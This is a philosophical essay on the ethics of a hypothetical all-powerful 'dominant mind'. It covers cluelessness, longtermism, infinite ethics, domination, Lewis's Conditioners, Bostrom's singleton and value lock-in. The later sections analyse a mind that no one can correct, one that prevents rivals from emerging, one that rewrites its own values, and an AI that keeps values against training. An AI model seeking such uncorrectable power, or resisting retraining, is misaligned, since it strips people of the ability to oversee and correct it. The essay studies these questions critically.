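A dominant mind would probably know far more than we do about what its actions will cause. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman illustrated how little we know with the example of a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his argument roughly as follows:

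1. Acts that affect who will be born usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who will be born, and many trivial acts lead to others that do.
3. So the effects we can foresee are a drop in the ocean.

Even holding a door open can delay a couple by a second, and so change which child they conceive that night. That child will have descendants, who will delay other couples. Lenman concluded from such effects that theories judging acts by their consequences cannot tell us what to do. Hilary Greaves thinks the problem is just as bad for other plausible theories, because they also give some weight to consequences.

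The obvious reply is that unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant from one than from the other. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) admits that nobody can independently prove that we should treat such effects as cancelling, but argues that we would have to give up practical rationality altogether if we didn't. *Clues for consequentialists* adds that some patterns of action tend to have better results than others, so we can still recommend those.

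As *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* explains, Greaves accepts the reply for what she calls *simple* cases but not for *complex* ones. In a complex case, we have reasons to expect effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, giving families mosquito nets saves children. The population may grow because more children survive, or shrink because parents who expect their children to live have fewer. A larger population may be good or bad for later generations. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. The paper argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

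*Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can track it. This seems right. If the bandit's mercy did lead to millions of deaths, those deaths mattered, though he wasn't to blame for them.

Greater knowledge could make some complex cases easy, and would also take away the bandit's defence. Suppose that mending the dam could save ten people in 500 years. A human engineer thinks her repair has a 5 per cent chance of lasting, so she expects it to save half a life and cures the fever instead. The dominant mind knows that its own repair has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, so it expects to save nine lives. The ten people are equally important in both cases, but they have a much stronger claim on the mind than on the engineer. Knowledge can also weaken a claim. If the mind learns that the river will have dried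 up by then, it no longer needs to mend the dam for their sake.

According to *Must God Create the Best?* (Adams 1972), Gottfried Leibniz held that human beings should keep to useful rules because they don't know most of the consequences of their acts, whereas God, who knows everything, must do whatever has the best consequences. If Leibniz was right, a mind would have less reason to follow ordinary rules as it learned more. But this applies only to rules that we follow because of our ignorance. If the mind has promised Maria a new roof, she may have a claim to it however much the mind knows.

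Even a very powerful mind may be limited in how far ahead it can predict. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* suggests that societies may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the present make large differences later. Suppose forecast errors double every year. A mind that measures the present 1,000 times more accurately than we do can then predict only about ten years further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. To predict 500 years further ahead, its measurements would need to be about 10¹⁵⁰ times more accurate than ours.

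### How long a difference lasts

The mind might still be able to improve the far future without forecasting the details. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses two simple models to test *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. In both models, an act raises the chance that the world will be in a better state, and each year there is some chance that an unrelated event cancels the act's effect.

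In the simpler model, the better state is worth the same amount, V, every year. If an act raises the probability of that state by p, and the yearly chance of its effect being wiped out is r, the expected benefit is about

p × V / r

Suppose the mind can build canals that raise the chance of clean water in the valley by 10 percentage points, and that clean water is worth 100 units of welfare a year. The canals then add an expected 10 units a year. If r is the yearly risk that this benefit disappears, the canals are worth 10/r in total, which is 100 units if r is 10 per cent, 1,000 if it is 1 per cent, and 100,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. If the mind could instead do 500 units of good tonight, its choice would depend on how long the canals' effect is likely to last. Here r works much like a discount rate, but because it measures risk, anyone can accept it without caring less about later people.

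In the other model, people spread out through space, so the amount at stake grows with roughly the cube of the time. The expected benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴, so making r ten times smaller makes the benefit 10,000 times larger, and a slight chance that r is tiny can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it does so only because of minute probabilities of enormous benefits. The same difficulty arose with the trillion apparent victims who were almost certainly not real.

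A dominant mind could reduce r by protecting what it had built. That would give it more reason to act for the far future, but would also make it harder for later generations to undo what they disliked.

### Ten trillion lives a second

The far future could contain a very large number of people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. More than 10¹³ potential lives are therefore lost for every second we delay settling it. If the people were computer simulations, Bostrom thinks the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

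Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so on his figures, reducing the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This suggests that the mind doesn't need to hurry, and that the time it spends on Maria's roof is not a catastrophe.

Pure time preference would greatly shorten the delay worth accepting for safety. If each future year is worth the same before discounting, then with a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, delaying the whole future by one year makes it about 1 per cent less valuable. Reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of only about one year. Bostrom thinks some discounting is compatible with his conclusion that delay loses an enormous amount of value, but the trade between speed and safety depends heavily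 on the rate.

The answer also depends on whether the 10¹³ people have any claim to exist. Bostrom considers a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist. Extinction would then be bad because it cuts existing lives short, not because it prevents later lives. In 2003, about six billion people would have lost an average of 40 years each. This would be a terrible loss, but Bostrom puts it in the same range as world poverty and disease. If existing people might live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, a person-affecting utilitarian has more reason to hurry than other utilitarians do.

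### People who owe the mind their existence

The person-affecting version has a problem because the mind's choices affect who will exist. If the mind controls the weather, it changes when people stay home, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, perhaps no one alive would have existed if the mind had chosen differently.

Suppose the mind strips the valley of its soil to build a monument. In 300 years, the villagers are poor and hungry, but their lives are still worth living. If the mind had left the soil alone, different people would have been born instead. So the hungry villagers can't say they would have been better off, and it is hard to identify anyone the mind has harmed. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. He thought the difference in who exists doesn't matter morally, so the mind's choice is as bad as it would be if the same people would have been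 born either way.

Adams discusses a smaller case, in which a couple want a child with a severe intellectual disability so that they can love it and help it flourish. They take a drug that changes their reproductive cells, and the child has a happy life on the whole. Adams thinks they have done something wrong, but not to the child, who could not have existed without the disability. If we feel they have wronged the child, he thinks we are probably confusing this case with injuring a child in the womb.

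Two of our meanings of "morality" lead to different conclusions here. If morality consisted only of duties owed to someone, the mind could strip the soil as long as everyone it affected had a life worth living. But if there are also reasons to promote what is good, the mind has a strong reason to leave the soil alone, even though nobody will have a complaint if it doesn't. Most people are more confident that stripping the soil is wrong than that every wrong must have a victim.

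But reasons to promote what is good seem to imply that the mind should also create as many happy people as it can. Many people accept an *asymmetry* here. They think we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be nothing but agony, but no duty to create someone just because she would be happy.

One explanation of the asymmetry is that a person we create in agony can complain, while someone we never create cannot. Adams says that merely possible beings have no rights, and that nobody can wrong them or be unkind to them. But nobody benefits if we don't create the person in agony, just as nobody loses if we don't create a happy person. So we can't explain the asymmetry by counting who gains and who loses, and have to say instead that causing a complaint matters in a way that causing a happy life doesn't.

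If happy lives gave the mind no reason to create people, it would also have a reason against creating a thousand people of whom 999 would be very happy and one would live in agony, and no reason in favour. By the same reasoning, ordinary people should stop having children, because some children always have terrible lives. It is more plausible that happy lives can justify creating people without requiring it. The mind could then leave the stars empty and care for the village. But it is still hard to justify the one person's agony to her by pointing to the others' happiness.

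### Must a creator create the best?

A mind that does create someone has to choose whom. Many philosophers have thought that a perfectly good God would create only the best possible world. Adams argues that God could create a lesser one without wronging anyone.

Adams argues that if God creates a lesser world, people who would have existed only in the best world have no complaint, because they don't exist. He then supposes that everyone in the lesser world has a life worth living, would not have existed in the best world, and would not have been happier in any other world. They have no complaint either. He also considers someone who would have been happier in some third world, and who complains that God should never create a world in which anybody is less happy than they could have been. If only the best world meets that standard, God would have had to create the best world to follow it,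 and the person complaining would never have existed.

Creating a lesser world might still show a defect of character. Plato thought a creator who held back would have to be envious. Adams answers that God could act from *grace*, a disposition to love people regardless of how much they deserve it. Someone with grace doesn't worry about whether he could have found a better person to love.

Adams's opponents say that the couple with the drug act badly because it is wrong to create a lesser being when one could have created a better one. Adams replies that a man who breeds goldfish does nothing wrong, though he could have bred dogs, which are more intelligent. He also imagines a drug that would give parents a child with superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness, and he doesn't think parents who decline it would do anything wrong. In his view, the couple act wrongly because they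 fail to respect God's purposes for human life. Someone who doesn't believe in God could use Parfit's explanation instead, but it would also count against declining the superhuman drug.

William Rowe, in *Can God Be Free?*, argues against Adams that if there is a best world God can create, God is not free to create any other, and that if there is always a better world, no perfect God could have created any world. Adams thinks it would be unreasonable to blame God for not choosing the best world when there isn't one. This seems fair, although it would be a poor excuse for creating a barely tolerable world.

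Adams's argument is a weaker defense of a dominant mind than of God. Suppose the mind makes servants who are fairly happy and would not otherwise have existed. By Adams's reasoning, creating them doesn't wrong them. But once they exist, the mind can free them or keep them working, and that choice makes the same servants better or worse off, so they can complain about how it treats them. The mind also shares its world with people it didn't make, who have a complaint if the servants eat their grain.

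### When the total is infinite

So far, every total has been finite. But the universe may go on for ever and contain infinitely many people. If they are all happy, total welfare is infinite. When the mind catches the beam and saves Maria's hand, it adds perhaps 5 units:

∞ + 5 = ∞

The total is the same as before, and would still be the same if the mind broke her fingers. If there are infinitely many miserable people as well, there may be no total at all, since ∞ − ∞ has no definite value. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that many of the theories that support longtermism would then imply that none of our options is better than any other, a problem called "infinitarian paralysis".

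Bostrom examined several repairs in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). One is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that get bigger when we add something to them. Catching the beam then makes the total larger, as it should. But suppose an endless line of people have welfare 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The running total alternates between 1 and 0. Whether the hyperreal total is 1 or 0 depends on a technical choice about how to assign it, and no fact about the people's lives determines which choice is right.

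Another repair is to count only the part of the world that an act can affect. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists Bostrom among those who have proposed limits of this kind. This works well for a villager who can affect only finitely many people, but badly for anyone with even a one in a trillion chance of affecting infinitely many, because an infinite benefit multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite. The mind would then have to ignore Maria and pursue that chance. Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid this, but it has the drawback we saw with the apparent victims, and a mind with more reach will face such chances more often than we do.

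Discounting the future is a third repair. At 1 per cent a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only 101 times as much as the first. Bostrom remarks in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians, who usually reject time discounting, may have to compromise because of infinite numbers. But discounting brings back the problem we started with, since a life now would again count as much as about 145 lives in 500 years. It also doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive at the same time, unless we discount for distance in space too.

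*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* treats *expansionism* as the leading approach. To compare two worlds, we start from some point, add up the welfare within a certain distance in each, and keep increasing the distance. If one world's total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, that world is better. Catching the beam therefore improves the world, because every large enough region containing Maria is better by 5 units. However, the method makes people's locations matter. Suppose infinitely many happy people alternate with infinitely many miserable ones. We could move them so that every mile contained ten happy people and one miserable one. Nobody would feel any better, but the world would count as improved.

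The mind could avoid totals. If catching the beam makes Maria better off and leaves everyone else as they were, the mind can see that catching it is better without adding up infinitely many lives. It can also compare saving her hand with saving two strangers' hands, because it can ignore everyone the choice doesn't affect. But if Lenman is right, the choice may affect everyone in later centuries. Catching the beam delays Maria by a few seconds, and if the world never ends, that delay could go on changing who is born for ever.

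## What changes when one agent's values settle everything?

Maria wants water from the river for her beans, and a miller upstream wants to dam it. Most villages settle such quarrels with rules about how much water each person may take. The dominant mind can settle this one by moving the river, or it can take all the water if it wants it for itself.

People use moral rules partly to settle disputes without fighting. The mind doesn't need rules for this purpose in its own disputes, because it would win the fight. The villagers still need rules among themselves, unless the mind is willing to settle even their smallest disputes. The mind can also decide who gets the river's water, but someone else may have had the better claim, just as a judge whom nobody can overrule may still get a case wrong.

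People also use morality to hold wrongdoers to account by blaming them, demanding apologies and sometimes punishing them. The prospect of this makes others behave better. If the mind floods Maria's field, she can blame it but can't fine it, and her blame won't deter it unless it cares about her opinion.

Justifying itself to others is useful even to the mind. People who have to explain a decision sometimes discover that it was a bad one, and Maria may know something about beans that the mind has overlooked. But nobody can make the mind listen when it doesn't want to.

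### Demands without force

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon made justification central to right and wrong. He held that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He discusses a county in which one landowner controls most of the water, needs nobody's cooperation and is furious when people question his position. Scanlon thinks it would be reasonable for the neighbours to insist that everyone is entitled to a minimum supply, even though this might be irrational because they could end up worse off.

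If the mind takes the landowner's place, the demand becomes more dangerous but no less reasonable. Whether Maria can reasonably reject a principle depends on what it would do to her and what the alternatives would do to others, not on how strong she is.

Stephen Darwall makes a related point in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. Or you could tell him to get off because it is *your* foot. The second is a demand, and you have the standing to make it even if you are too weak to push him away. A robber, by contrast, can make you hand over your wallet but has no standing to demand it.

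Darwall also thinks that someone who feels guilty accepts the demand and makes it of himself. If he is right, the mind can be accountable even if no one stronger exists to hold it to account. It only has to be able to recognise what Maria may demand of it.

A prisoner in a secret jail may demand to know why he is there, even if nobody can enforce that demand. A sceptic might call the demand meaningless for that reason, but it would be odd to think that he lost his standing to ask when the guards locked the door. Similarly, if Maria had such standing before the mind became powerful, her weakness is a poor reason to think she has lost it. Someone who thinks justice rests on mutual advantage can still deny that she ever had it, but that is a different objection, about where her standing comes from.

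### A kind master

Suppose the mind answers Maria's questions politely and always gives her water. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say she is still unfree because she is subject to *domination*. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, or master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often treat slavery as the clearest case.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it with a different one (usually by adding a penalty), or mislead you about it. They dominate you if they can interfere more or less at will, whether or not they do. In his example, an employer could fire workers for talking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time, so they speak freely only because the employer allows it.

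*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) builds on Isaiah Berlin's picture of freedom as a set of open doors. Berlin thought that every door must be open, including the ones you don't want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he wants. We might also say that if they were enough, you could free yourself by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving them open.

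By Pettit's test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The villagers can't do this with the mind, however gentle it is. If they don't know how powerful it is, they may feel no fear, but Pettit thinks people can be dominated without realising it.

Suppose the mind cannot give up its power. It can promise never to interfere, but it could break that promise. Pettit contrasts domination with *subordination*, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny considers the more basic complaint. On Kolodny's view, as Pettit presents it, one side's greater power makes the other an inferior only if it affects how they treat each other, for example because the stronger welcomes it or the weaker submits to it. So the mind could stop subordinating Maria by refusing to use or endorse its power, but it would still dominate her because it would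 still be able to interfere.

If the mind can't avoid dominating the villagers, it is hard to blame it for doing so. Their complaint would be about their situation rather than anything the mind had done. Still, Pettit wouldn't treat their situation as mere bad luck, like living under a volcano, because they need the mind's permission to act as they choose. That difference would matter even if the volcano were more dangerous than the mind.

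Pettit holds that an agent can dominate others only if it knows about its power, because it can't use means it doesn't know it has. The mind could therefore end the domination by making itself forget how strong it is, though it would then stop catching roof beams too. Pettit also thinks the prospect of being slighted or shunned can be enough to restrain the powerful. This might work on a mind that couldn't bear the villagers' contempt, but not if it could change its own feelings whenever they became inconvenient.

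It is less clear how much this matters. If Maria knew that the mind would never interfere, she would have nothing to fear from it, but she would still be planting her beans only because it let her. Some people would mind this a great deal, while others would happily accept it in return for water. The mind might also protect her from a landlord who could evict her on a whim, leaving her with one master instead of two. Pettit's argument shows that the mind's kindness doesn't make her free, but not that she would be better off without the mind.

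### The people who make consciences

The villagers can at least object to what the mind does, but with enough power it could make sure that every child in the valley grew up to approve of it.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones. He worried that a few people, whom he called the *Conditioners*, could one day give everyone born after them whatever values they chose.

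Teachers have always tried to shape children. But Lewis pointed out that they mostly failed, and that they believed the morality they taught applied to them as well. He called this shared traditional morality the *Tao*. Such teachers were like old birds teaching young ones to fly, whereas the Conditioners would stand outside the Tao and manufacture consciences. His argument runs roughly as follows:

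1. The Conditioners can give later people any conscience, so they have to decide which.
2. To decide on principle, they need a standard, such as duty or the survival of the species.
3. But they are also deciding whether people should go on caring about duty or survival, so neither can be the standard.
4. Their own wants never claimed to be justified, so these survive when they give up every standard.
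5. The Conditioners will therefore act on whichever want is strongest.

Lewis thought the Conditioners' motives would come from things like heredity, digestion and the weather. He accepted that some of their impulses might be kind. But unless they judged that kindness is good, they would have no reason to encourage those impulses over any others, so everyone's happiness would depend on chance. He wasn't arguing that power corrupts people, though he did conjecture that the Conditioners would envy and hate the people they had conditioned.

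Joe Carlsmith rejects the third step in a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He argues that if we could make ourselves love rocks and cruelty instead of joy, we could refuse because we love joy and don't want a world without it. Lewis would object that we are then using our love of joy to judge itself. Carlsmith answers that we can't judge our values without using any of them, and that using them this way isn't confused.

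He seems to be right. The mind that ran Ida's hospital had a reason to keep its goal of relieving pain, because Ida would suffer if it dropped the goal. A mind that can rewrite its own values still has reasons like this, as long as it cares about something other than its own pleasure.

Lewis could say that such a mind has not left the Tao, since he allowed that people can improve a morality from within, as a poet changes a language. If so, his argument applies only to minds that have already given up every value except their own wants, and he hasn't shown that being able to shape values would make a mind do that.

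A cruel mind could keep its values in the same way. So Lewis was right that much would depend on chance, at least from the villagers' point of view, since they don't choose the mind's starting values.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis was too quick to call every influence on later people's values tyranny. If someone could create either Alice, who would care only about paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, and they chose Bob, they wouldn't have enslaved him. Bob would be glad to exist, and he would act on his own values even if his maker had predicted everything he would do. Creating him would be very different from breaking into Alice's house while she slept and rewiring her brain to make her more like Bob.

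This distinction has hard cases. Young children already exist but don't have settled values, so their parents can't simply ask what they would endorse. Carlsmith also accepts that we may sometimes change a person's values by force. He thinks we may shoot a dart that makes its target permanently kind at a Nazi who is about to kill five children, but not at a harmless woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. He thinks people who train artificial minds may face the same problem, because training keeps altering a system that might already have values it wants to keep.

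Pettit's account also suggests that even if Bob's maker didn't enslave him by creating him, it dominates him if it can still rewire him whenever it likes, so Bob would be freer if his maker had died.

### When nobody can replace it

Human tyrants die, and some are overthrown first. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, discusses a kind of power that might last. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain.

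A singleton need not be a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could produce one, if its followers favoured one another until it was in everyone else's interest to join. A singleton might leave most decisions to its inhabitants and be almost undetectable in daily life. A world government wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

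A singleton's main advantage is that it can solve coordination problems. For example, two rival states may both want to stop building weapons, but neither dares to stop first. A singleton could make them both stop. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or keep one group from using a new technology to take everything.

The main disadvantage of a singleton is that nothing outside it can correct its mistakes. If a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere else to go and nothing to compare it with. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. He also thinks that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable.

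Writers on *value lock-in* worry that this would make one set of values permanent. Carlsmith mentions Will MacAskill's 2022 discussion of the idea, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years, and a more detailed treatment by Lukas Finnveden and others. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill later argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that people this century will be able to predictably affect how well the far future goes.

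Locking in its values would be a mistake even for a mind whose values are fairly good. Suppose someone in 1700 had been able to make the moral opinions of educated Europeans permanent. That would have preserved some good opinions, along with a widespread acceptance of slavery. Our own opinions may include something as bad. A mind that leaves its values open to change may also change them for the worse, so it has some reason to lock in the ones it is surest of. But if it waits, it can usually still lock them in later, whereas it may never be able to undo locking in the wrong ones.

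### What would it do with a million?

If every mind came to see what was good and wanted to bring it about, it wouldn't matter very much whose values settled everything, because even a world dictator could be trusted to do good eventually. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this.

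Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and a powerful person with a brilliant adviser could ask only how to get what they already want. Similarly, suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after many years of moral reflection you would give the money to someone else. You would probably still buy the present.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them and aren't motivated by them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who think that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are best. A single dominant mind doesn't need to agree with anyone, but the outcome then depends entirely on the conclusions it reaches.

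They take another argument for optimism more seriously. Most people want things for themselves and also care a little about others. Their selfish wants usually weaken as they are met. A second house does less for its owner than the first, but a thousandth rescued child matters as much as the first. So an agent that becomes rich enough might spend nearly everything on others even if it is not very generous.

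We can work this out for a mind that values its own consumption, *c*, logarithmically, and values others' good at a constant 0.001 for each unit, *g*, that it gives them:

value = ln(c) + 0.001 × g

Once the mind has spent c units on itself, spending one more on itself is worth about 1/c. When c is 100, that is 0.01, ten times the value of giving the unit away. When c reaches 1,000, spending the unit on itself and giving it away are both worth 0.001. So the mind spends the first 1,000 units on itself and gives away the rest.

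| Total wealth | Spends on itself | Gives away | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

The mind cares about others as much in the first row as in the last. If it cared a thousand times less, it would keep the first million units, but with a billion it would still give away 99.9 per cent.

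But if the mind doesn't care about others at all, the 0.001 becomes zero, and it gives nothing away no matter how rich it is. Adam Smith observed that the baker provides our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence, but self-interest gives the mind no such reason to provide for others, because it doesn't need customers.

The result also fails if one of the mind's selfish wants never tails off. Suppose it likes statues of itself, and every unit it spends on them is worth 0.002 to it, however many it already has. It will then spend 500 units on ordinary comforts and the rest on statues, so with a million units it spends 999,500 on statues and gives nothing away. If statues were worth 0.0005 a unit instead, it would build none and give away 999,000. When two wants never tail off, a small difference in how much the mind values them decides where almost everything goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse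 give similar examples, such as someone who wants ever more shrines to their own image or blissful copies of themselves.

Very rich people don't seem to behave like the mind in the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, this would earn $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion, around 6 per cent of that income. One explanation is that their concern for others also diminishes as they give more. If the mind valued others' good as 0.064 × ln(g), it would give away about 6 per cent of its wealth however rich it became.

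Billionaires are an imperfect guide to how a dominant mind would behave. Some plan to give their money away later, and some spend a lot on outdoing other billionaires, which a mind without rivals wouldn't need to do. But such a mind might spend without limit on preventing any rival from appearing. It might also give generously to the wrong cause. For example, it could spend 999,000 units on temples because it thought the villagers really needed a correct religion.

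MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in *moral trade*, in which people with different values each get most of what they want. For example, people who want a comfortable and fairly familiar future could have the Milky Way, while utilitarians fill the other galaxies with happy beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power as an obstacle, because trade works best when several groups have something to offer. The utilitarians in this example would have nothing to offer if the mind owned every galaxy.

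Concentrating power in one mind may have one advantage, because nobody could then carry out a threat against that mind's wishes. When groups bargain, one of them can threaten to do something terrible unless the others give way. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract money from someone who does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few such threats, if people carried them out, could destroy much of the future's value.

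If the mind is like the one in the table, the villagers could be very rich, but their 999,000 units depend on the 0.001 in its formula. If the mind can rewrite its own values, it can change that number to zero, and the villagers couldn't stop it.
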